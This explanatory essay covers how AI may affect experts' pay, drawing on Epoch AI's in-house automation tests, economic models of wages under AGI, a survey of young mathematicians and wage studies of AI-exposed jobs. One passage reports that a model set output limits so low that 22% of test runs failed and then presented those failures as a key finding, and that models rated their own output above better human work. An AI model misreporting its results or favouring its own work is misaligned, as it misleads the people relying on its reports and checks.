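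Experts also know things that nobody has written down. AI can often learn skills experts can't put into words, but it is harder for it to get local knowledge, such as which client always pays late or whose objection will stop a project. Garicano adds that people may withhold such information because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position.

A new employee picks up a lot of this by doing the job. AI models have been bad at learning this way, but that is starting to change. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, including Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. A game gives much quicker and clearer feedback than an office does, so the result is little more than a sign of progress.

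### How AI did at Epoch's own work

Most tests of AI on professional work leave these abilities out. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three well-known benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply full automation of a profession. Epoch AI therefore began testing models on its own staff's work.

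In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new hire, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the models on the percentage of requirements they met, using the list it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

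Hong tested newer models in the November round, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 reached 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. This is a small example of the O-ring problem, because one bad setting made the conclusion wrong.

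The models mainly lacked judgement. In October they did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 put far too much into a chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious flaw in anything meant to check AI's work.

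These results come from one small research organisation, and they probably understate what AI can do there. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that AI can do biases the test towards tasks it fails.

### How long a bottleneck lasts

The main objection to everything above is that a human bottleneck protects pay only until a model gets past it. The chart-making task is a small example. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work without a perfect way to check charts, because errors became rare enough and a bad chart is easy to fix. A wrong diagnosis does far more harm, so doctors will go on checking for longer, but the same reasoning applies to them. A second AI could also check the first, although the models' preference for their own work suggests that they aren't ready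 to judge open-ended tasks.

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho considers his own job. He reasons that if AI learned to write better podcast questions than the staff, the bottleneck would move to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects bottlenecks to keep moving for surprisingly long, because people often discover a difficult part of a job only when the rest has become easy. He also expects AI to overcome the last bottlenecks eventually, some years after 2029 in his own job.

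The pace is hard to judge from Epoch's scores. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's Fable gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, about a month apart, while OpenAI's Astra gained nothing.

Employment may not be a warning sign either, because an occupation could be hiring quickly just before AI learns its last task. With free AI and an elasticity of 1.5, the earlier arithmetic gives 1.4 times the original headcount when AI does half the work, 3.2 times at 90%, ten times at 99% and zero at 100%. The lack of warning matters most to people choosing a career, because a bottleneck that lasts five years is worth a lot to a qualified lawyer but very little to someone who will spend most of those years in training.

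## What happens to experts' pay if AI can do all of their work

If AI could do the whole of an expert's job, and clients didn't care who did it, nobody would pay the expert more than the AI costs. She could still earn something, because AI runs on chips and electricity, which cost money. The most she could charge for an hour is

ceiling wage = computing needed for an hour's worth of her work × price of computing

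A central result of *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concerns pay in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work people do.

Suppose an AI needs 40 units of computing, at $5 a unit, to do an hour of a tax adviser's work. The computing costs $200, which sets a ceiling on her hourly pay. She charges $90, so replacing her with AI would cost more than keeping her. If the price of computing halves every year, the ceiling falls to $100 after one year and $50 after two, which is less than she charges now.

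| Year | Price per unit | Ceiling per hour | Her hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $200 | $90 |
| 1 | $2.50 | $100 | $90 |
| 2 | $1.25 | $50 | at most $50 |
| 3 | $0.63 | $25 | at most $25 |

Her pay stays the same for just over a year after AI can do her job, then falls with the price of computing. If better software also halved every year the amount of computing needed to do her work, the upper limit on her pay would be $50 after one year and $12.50 after two.

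The steady halving is hypothetical, and much of the dispute about pay is over whether the price would keep falling. That depends on what other buyers would pay for computing, as well as on the cost of making chips. For example, a company won't use its computing power for tax returns if a drug developer would pay twice as much for it.

The ceiling also doesn't depend on how long the expert trained. A mathematician's ceiling could be lower than a plumber's, because mathematics and logic need relatively little computing, while seeing, moving and handling objects need a great deal. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds it to Restrepo's equations and finds that people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time.

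### Why pay could stop keeping up with the economy

Restrepo assumes that the world's supply of computing keeps growing without limit, and that researchers eventually find a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or food. He calls other work supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

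In this model, AI ends up doing bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back a growing economy. People can still do this work alongside AI, and they earn exactly what the computing they save is worth. AI may never take over some of the supplementary work, but the people who do it earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If they earned more, it would be cheaper to use AI instead.

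In the long run, each extra unit of computing adds the same amount to output, so the price of computing levels off, and the ceiling on experts' pay levels off with it, above zero. Meanwhile the economy grows as fast as computing does. A lawyer could earn as much as today in a society a thousand times richer, while workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research and so improves technology. Each unit of computing then becomes more productive, and his formula for output implies that pay keeps rising, though workers' share of income still disappears.

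Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI. If a group of them could produce more by working as they used to, in a zone without AI, a competitive economy would already have them doing so. But this applies only to total pay, so a surgeon's earnings could fall by 80% as long as other people's rose enough. He also says the argument fails if people and AI need the same scarce resources, such as land.

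How experts' pay reaches its final level depends on whether automation is limited by computing or by know-how. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough of it to make that worthwhile, and pay reaches that ceiling without a sudden drop. If computing is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, experts with one task left that AI can't do may earn a large premium, which disappears when somebody works out how to automate that task.

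The human brain is a poor guide to how much computing AI needs, so Restrepo's figures are weak evidence that computing is very scarce. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which means all the world's computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a basic computer can do a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

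### Why pay can rise before it falls

Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing they need. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and having more of one makes the others more valuable.

When machines take over the first tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable because machine work is plentiful. As automation continues, people have fewer and fewer tasks to move into. Eventually there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, and some people have to do tasks that machines also do. Everyone's pay then equals the cost of having a machine do those shared tasks.

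Let s be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the number of machines per worker, where one machine does as much as one person. That point comes when s = K / (K + 1). Before then, with moderately strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and productivity set to 1, Korinek and Suh's equations give

pay = [(1 − s) / (s² / K + (1 − s)²)]²

With ten machines per worker, this works out as follows.

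| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Pay | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Pay peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks, then falls by almost 80%, although output never falls. Pay drops while there are still tasks that only people can do.

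The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so firms build more of them. That makes human work scarce again and pushes pay back up. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment, and simulate it in four ways.

In one simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and pay both grow at around 2% a year. In another, machines can do every task after 20 years, and pay rises slightly, then collapses before the 20 years are up. The parameter values imply that pay settles at about 36% of its starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, pay collapses after about three. In the fourth simulation, machines take over many tasks quickly, then the remaining difficult ones slowly. Pay also collapses, but starts to recover around year nine,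 when firms have built enough machines.

Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so they are inputs to the model, not predictions. Nobody knows whether the supply of difficult tasks will run out, which matters more than either figure.

The collapse is consistent with Restrepo's reassurance about total pay. He compares pay with what it would be in an economy with no computing at all, and pay in the table also ends exactly where it was with no machines. Experts today will compare their future pay with their current salary, which machines have already helped to raise, and in both models it could fall below that level.

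Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills. In that case, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more from their expertise because machines can't yet do their work, while most people's labour loses much of its value.

### Whether scarce computing would protect pay

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful, and argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by doing it. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because he could not spend his typing hours making deals.

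Computing power limits AI as time limits the venture capitalist. In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing produces $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work, while a human doctor produces $200. The same gigaflop would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so AI is used for that and the human doctor still sees patients.

The ceiling formula gives the same answer. With one gigaflop, the AI doctor produces five times as much as the human, so replacing her takes a fifth of a gigaflop. At $2,000 a gigaflop, that costs $400, twice the value of an hour of her work. But if computing became so plentiful that a gigaflop cost $500, replacing her would cost $100. She might still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she would earn no more than half her old pay.

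Smith replies that computing won't become cheap in this sense, however much of it there is, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* relies on a similar premise, that demand for computing rises faster as its unit cost falls. This premise could be true, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. In Restrepo's basic model, where computing is the binding limit, its price falls and then levels off.

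Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI goes further. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that people would always have a comparative advantage in something and would gain from trading with AI. He denies that this guarantees any particular wage, even one that buys enough food. He starts with a standard equation for a country's output, Y:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and railways, and a and b measure how much labour and capital each contribute. In a competitive market, pay equals what one more worker would add to output:

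pay = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

AGI can replace any worker, so each new AI system adds to the supply of labour. Suppose the exponents on labour and capital are a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. If labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, pay falls to 16% of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, pay falls to 63%. The exponents add up to only 0.9 because production also needs things like land, which nobody can make more of. In this second case, technology would have to improve by 58% to restore pay to its old level.

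Barnett thinks technology could well improve that fast for many years, but he doubits it could do so forever, because even 1% annual growth would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive after 30,000 years. Once progress slows, he expects pay to fall below what a person needs to live on, because an AI worker could eventually need less energy than a human one. He guesses that the chance of this is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though his equation contains no dates. He also stresses that people could live on other income, such as dividends or welfare.

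Smith had already conceded part of this. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed when motor vehicles arrived, because the land and care they needed had more profitable uses. People also need land and energy, and demand from AI could raise the price of both. When he reposted the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, he added that it could be read as an argument for limiting data centres.

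Both writers therefore accept the principle of comparative advantage, but they disagree about what will limit the supply of AI. If the limit is something people don't need, such as chip factories, computing can stay expensive while food and housing stay affordable. Smith thinks this is plausible, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. If the limit is energy or land, the shortage that keeps computing expensive also raises people's cost of living. Barnett has the better argument about the very long run, but it doesn't show which limit will matter most in the next 20 years.

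Even if Smith is right that people would still be well paid, their expertise could lose its value. He says the well-paid human job might be hairdressing or bricklaying. He also worries that AI could take over medicine for ten years and that human doctors would then be needed again, after medical schools had declined.

### Work that people want a person to do

Experts can charge more than AI does if clients prefer a human. If AI does a job for $25 an hour and clients will pay $40 an hour extra for a person, the person can charge up to $65 an hour. Cheaper computing lowers only the $25.

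*On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples of jobs that could remain for people, though it adds that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. People still keep horses for pleasure, but there are far fewer horses than when they pulled carts. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (Imas and Trammell, 2026), the first candidate for what will stay scarce is the "relational sector", meaning work in which human contact is part of what the customer is buying.

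Restrepo is sceptical about how far this preference for human work extends. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. I suspect he is right to assume that few would when the result matters more than the human contact. His point is much weaker for a football match, where spectators want to watch people play.

Society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep pay growing even when machines could do everything.

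Customers' preference for humans doesn't by itself preserve the pay premium for expertise, because more than eight billion people can provide human contact. A therapist whose patients want a person to talk to would compete with anyone who is good company, unless patients also valued her training or the law required it. Top athletes, by contrast, earn a lot because people want to watch the best humans, and few people are that good.

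### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics is a useful case because AI has become extremely good at the work mathematicians are best known for. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists some of the year's results. In May, an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. An AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on open problems.

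In November, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The work took him and Claude about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean has confirmed every step, but people do not yet understand the argument.

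Universities pay mathematicians to teach, supervise students and decide which questions are worth asking, as well as to prove theorems. A proof that nobody understands arguably increases the need for people who can explain it. But one mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues doubted that anyone would fund the explaining of AI proofs on a large scale. AI may also learn to explain its proofs.

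Another respondent imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI for a professor and $40,000 on a postdoc, a temporary researcher. If both produced the same work, the most a postdoc could be paid would be $2,000, or 5% of the original $40,000. The comparison is weaker if the university also values the postdoc's teaching and judgement, or wants to train future professors.

AI also makes mathematical expertise harder to prove, except for professors who established their reputations before AI. Hiring committees have relied on published papers to judge young researchers, and one respondent asked how a committee could recognise ability if AI can replicate the papers.

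Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports on a survey of 268 graduate students (about 85%) and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. In the survey, 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

The 69.9% figure doesn't show how much respondents' plans changed, since a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a decision to leave. Brandenberger et al. recruited respondents through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and say the survey isn't rigorous data collection. It closed on 8 October, but almost everyone had answered before OpenAI's release on 6 October, so opinion may be gloomier now.

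AI may not be the only cause. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government changed its science funding in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia had dropped by 22 percentage points in six months. Some young mathematicians also depend on US government grants.

Mathematicians interviewed in the summer were more optimistic. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 of them in Philadelphia for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many expected AI to complement their work in the near future. One survey respondent was getting more done with AI but had become much more pessimistic, because it might soon overtake them at the remaining tasks too. Someone on the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve who expected the fall would have the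 same mixed reaction.

The survey measured expectations, not vacancies, hires or salaries, so it can't show that any mathematician has lost a job to AI. Tenured professors have secure posts, and departments do much of their hiring once a year, so an early effect would more likely appear in the number of posts departments advertise for 2027 than in total employment.

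## What pay data show about the value of expertise so far

The first experiments with generative AI suggested that it would help novices catch up with experts. In one, by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals each wrote two pieces typical of their jobs, such as press releases and short reports, and half could use ChatGPT for the second.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and close to zero for the best. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant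 did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

Later experiments had less consistent results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants in 2023 and found that AI improved the work of the weaker half by 43% and of the stronger half by 17%. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while the struggling ones did about 8% worse. This is probably because a business owner has to judge which advice to follow, while a support agent can often send the suggested reply. All these experiments used models far weaker than today's.

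Even where AI narrows the gap in output between novices and experts, it may not narrow the gap in pay. Suppose a novice writes six product descriptions a day and an expert writes ten, at $20 each, so they earn $120 and $200. With AI, the novice writes ten and the expert eleven, but so many people can now write them that the price drops to $10. The novice then earns $100 a day instead of $120, despite producing two-thirds more. If the expert moves to difficult commissions that still bring in $200 a day, the pay gap grows from $80 to $100.

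### Freelancers and AI trainers

Freelance prices can change with the next contract, so they should react to AI before salaries do. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on the platform Upwork after ChatGPT came out. In the most affected occupations, mainly writing, freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. They therefore earned roughly 3% less per job, although the jobs may also have been smaller. A good record on the platform didn't protect freelancers, which suggests that AI doesn't hurt only beginners.

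AI has also created a new market for expertise. AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade the material that models learn from. Mercor, a firm that recruits these experts, said in late 2025 that it paid them about $85 an hour on average.

Fees like these are a poor guide to what the same knowledge will earn elsewhere. An AI company can use a lawyer's corrections in a model that serves millions of people, so it can afford to pay more than any single client would. It also has no reason to keep paying for a skill once the model has learned it. High fees for AI training work therefore don't show whether legal expertise will become more or less valuable.

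### Pay in exposed sectors

Most experts are employees, and their pay changes more slowly. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compares pay across US industries since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

| | Employment | Average weekly pay, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| The tenth of industries most exposed to AI | −1% | +8.5% |
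| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI and pay growth across 205 occupations. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) confirms that exposed jobs tend to be well paid already, so only changes in pay can show AI's effect.

Davis suspected that the flat average hid two opposite effects. AI may replace knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates offer, while making knowledge gained on the job more useful. To test this, he calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn entry-level ones. The median premium was 40%, with premiums below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

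He then asked whether exposure had different effects on pay in occupations with different premiums. For an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, the change in annual pay growth was:

- −0.28 percentage points where experience earns no premium
- −0.05 points at the median premium, which is indistinguishable from zero
- +0.2 points where the premium is higher than in 90% of occupations

The pattern fits Autor and Thompson's theory, since the same AI would be taking over the expert part of a junior's job and the routine part of a senior's. But the effects are small, with even the largest adding up to less than 1% of pay over three years.

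Davis concludes that the returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, but his test doesn't establish this. He gave each occupation a single premium and looked at where average pay had grown faster. He did not measure whether the gap between experienced and entry-level pay had widened, so he could have found the same result if lawyers' pay had grown quickly at every level of experience.

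### Why average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise

A more basic problem with the averages in the table is that they can rise when the mix of workers changes, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm employs four juniors at $60,000 and six seniors at $120,000, for an average of $96,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises 9% to $105,000.

Employment losses in AI-exposed sectors are concentrated among workers under 25. In exposed roles, pay has risen while employment has fallen, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, interpret as a sign that firms are using fewer, more experienced workers.

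The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If a share s of the workforce disappears, and those workers earned r times the average, then

rise in average pay = s(1 − r) / (1 − s)

Computer systems design lost 5% of its jobs. If those jobs paid half the industry average, losing them would raise average pay by 2.6% even if nobody got a raise. Pay in the industry grew about nine percentage points more than pay nationally, so on these assumptions the job losses would explain less than a third of the difference.

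But a 5% fall in headcount can conceal larger changes in who is employed. Suppose the industry lost juniors equal to 10% of its workforce and added seniors equal to 5%, paid 1.3 times the average salary. Headcount would still fall by 5%, but average pay would rise by nearly 7%, which is most of the lead. Davis's industry figures are therefore good evidence that pay has not collapsed, but weak evidence that any particular programmer is better off.

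The bias can also be downward. If AI let firms fill expert jobs with less experienced people, average pay in those jobs would fall even if nobody already in them took a pay cut.

### Apollo's estimate of a 6.7% fall

The most alarming figure comes from Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that may trade in the markets its research covers. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) measure an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks, weighted by importance, that appear in records of people using Anthropic's model Claude. They call an occupation highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5. Only 11 of their 321 occupations do, including computer programmers, data entry keyers and financial analysts.

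They compared the change in pay in exposed occupations with the change in others, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is

log(real pay) = β × exposure × after + occupation effect + year effect

"After" is 1 from 2023 to 2025 and 0 from 2015 to 2022. The occupation effect removes permanent differences, such as analysts always earning more than clerks. The year effect removes changes that affect everyone, such as a recession. β (beta) is the extra change in exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out, once these are removed.

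Edlich and Slok estimate a β of −0.067 for pay. They describe this as a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, but their equation concerns the level of pay, so the estimate means that real pay was about 6.5% lower than if it had moved in line with pay in other occupations.

They found no significant effect on employment and inferred that firms are taking AI's gains by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Their figures don't establish that, because the employment estimate is −6.4%, almost the same as the estimate for pay, and is so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 21% fall to an 11% rise.

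The pay result also depends heavily on the cut-off. The fall shrinks to 1.9% with a cut-off of 0.4, and to 1.7% with a cut-off of 0.6, where it is not statistically significant. Edlich and Slok write that their main estimate lies between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either.

A possible explanation comes from another of their tables, which gives an estimate for blue-collar occupations even though none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. Comparing highly exposed occupations with the rest could not produce that estimate, so they probably used the exposure score itself in at least some of the equations. β would then measure the effect of moving from no AI use to AI use in every task. If the main estimate works the same way, it overstates the pay gap between real occupations. The 11 have an average score of 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the difference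 in pay would be about 3%.

The raw figures in the appendix are milder still. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9% across the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321. Edlich and Slok count 5.8 million affected workers, but almost half of them are customer service representatives, whose real pay rose by 2.6% over those two years.

Some occupations commonly said to have been hurt by AI do show losses in the appendix. Real pay fell by 12.7% for writers and authors and by 6.1% for computer programmers, and employment in both fell by more than 10%. Translators' pay fell by only 2%, and their numbers grew slightly. Figures for single occupations are noisy, however. In the same table, radio announcers' pay fell by half and fashion designers' pay rose by a third, and AI is unlikely to have caused either change.

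The exposure scores also have a weakness, because Claude's users aren't typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, changed only the AI platform that supplied the usage records in an employment study, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Switching between records from one company's consumer and business customers changed whether the effect was positive or negative.

### A survey that reacts slowly

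Apollo's pay figures come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a large survey of US employers run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each year's figures combine three years of responses, because the largest employers answer only once every three years. The Bureau warns that this makes the figures less useful for studying change over time.

Statisticians have to update the older responses. For the 2015 figures, they applied the growth in a broader index of labour costs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under that method, if one occupation's pay suddenly fell 6% behind the index, only a third of the responses would reflect the fall in the first year. The published figure would fall behind the index by about 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 6% in the third.

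Pooling therefore tends to hide a recent fall in pay, so it can't explain why Apollo found one. Changes in how the survey classifies occupations are a bigger threat to the result, because an occupation's average pay can jump when its definition changes to cover a different group of people. California EDD's *OEWS Wages* discourages comparisons between years partly for this reason.

### Pay for new jobs

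*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), a more careful study, also finds that pay has fallen. It uses the same official survey but first converts the occupation codes to a common set. It measures exposure using estimates by Eloundou and co-authors, which describe what AI could do and so don't depend on who uses Claude. It covers only office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services, and compares occupations within the same industry and year.

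They also used data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job adverts. This let them compare occupations within the same firm and look at pay for new jobs, which changes sooner than the pay of existing staff. The table shows the pay gap between an occupation more exposed than 90% of others and one more exposed than only 10%, compared with the gap before ChatGPT.

| Kind of pay | Year | Change |
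|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay of all workers (official survey) | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new jobs | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior jobs | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level jobs | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior jobs | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

These are relative changes. Pay in computer systems design can grow faster than pay in the rest of the economy, as Davis found, while the industry's most exposed workers fall behind their colleagues.

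Azar and colleagues adjusted for sex, race, education and experience to check whether firms had started hiring different people, and the result barely changed. But starting pay fell by more overall than at any of the three ranks, which would not normally happen if the mix of ranks had stayed the same. Differences between the samples may explain some of this. The rest would have to come from a shift in new jobs towards lower ranks, which is not a pay cut for the same work. The figures for each rank are therefore a better guide to the price of expertise than the overall fall of 10.8%.

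The size of the fall is uncertain too. In analysing the official survey, Azar and colleagues gave more weight to some occupations to make the more and less exposed groups comparable. The average fall since 2023 is 4.6% with this weighting and about 1.3% without it, though the smaller figure is still statistically significant. In the Revelio data, the fall appears even in comparisons within the same occupation at the same firm. I think it's plausible that pay in exposed jobs has fallen by a few percent, but I'm much less sure that it has fallen by 10%.

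Junior workers have lost the most, although early experiments found that AI raised their output the most. Among people in junior jobs, the largest estimated fall was for those over 40, so youth does not explain the losses. Knowing how to use AI seems to help. Workers who list AI skills on their profiles have starting pay 8 to 9% higher than comparable colleagues, though they may be stronger candidates in other ways.

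Azar and colleagues found no clear change in employment, which doesn't match either of Autor and Thompson's simple cases. Employment should have risen if exposed jobs had only become easier to enter, and fallen if AI had only reduced demand. Both effects may be happening at once, or employers may be adjusting pay before headcount.

Employers also seem to have gained bargaining power. The annual rate at which people in the most exposed jobs move directly to another employer has fallen by 2.8 percentage points, or 29%. A worker with no other job to go to has to accept lower pay even if her skills are as useful as ever.

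To illustrate, Azar and colleagues use a standard formula for how far pay falls short of what a worker produces:

(value produced − pay) / pay = 1 / (2 × E)

In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, a 1% raise reduced departures by 5.2% before ChatGPT's release and by 2.9% afterward. The gap between the value workers produce and what they are paid therefore widened from about 10% of pay to 17%. If workers still produced as much as before, the wider gap would lower their pay by about 6%.

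The formula that seems to explain the fall also implies a loss of about 7% in the least exposed fifth, where workers had less bargaining power to begin with. By this calculation, weaker bargaining power could have held down pay across office work, but it can't explain why the most exposed workers fell behind the rest.

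## Why capable AI takes years to spread through workplaces

The best AI models can finish tasks about ten times as long as they could a year ago, but the time they save people at work has grown much more slowly. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that generative AI saved American workers 1.6% of their working hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026.

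A firm that hears a model can do a task has a lot to do before it uses the model every day. It has to find out whether the model works on the firm's own cases and is worth the cost. Then it has to give the model access to its data, comply with the law, sign a contract and get staff to use the model. For the largest gains, it also has to reorganize work around the model.

### Reliability and cost

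Many American hospitals use software from the medical records company Epic to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, according to a passage by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports that the software's second version is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but that only 13 to 26% of its alerts are correct.

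A fairly accurate model can be wrong this often because sepsis is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Staff would get 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. For even half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 2%. Epic's tool is a narrow predictive model, but the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot looking for fraud or for a dangerous clause in a contract.

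Better models shorten this step directly. Firms can also begin with work where mistakes are cheap to fix, such as first drafts.

The subscription may be a small part of the cost of using AI. Suppose a company spends $200,000 connecting AI to its accounts and testing it, and then saves $10 on every invoice. With 100,000 invoices a year it recovers the money in less than three months, but with 2,000 it needs ten years. This helps explain why adoption depends so much on a company's size. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of US workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use AI within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten. Suppliers can help small firms by building the connection once and selling it to thousands of them.

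### Data, law and purchasing

Medical secretaries do a lot of work that AI is good at. Exposure scores predict that 61% of them would use it, but only 16.8% do, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 workers. Medical secretaries mostly handle confidential records, which employers can't let them paste into any chatbot they choose.

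Companies that already store the records can speed this up by adding AI to their own software. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, can also use the same screens as an employee, so nobody has to build a special connection. But the employer then has to trust it with an employee's permissions, and a mistake can do more damage than a bad paragraph in a draft.

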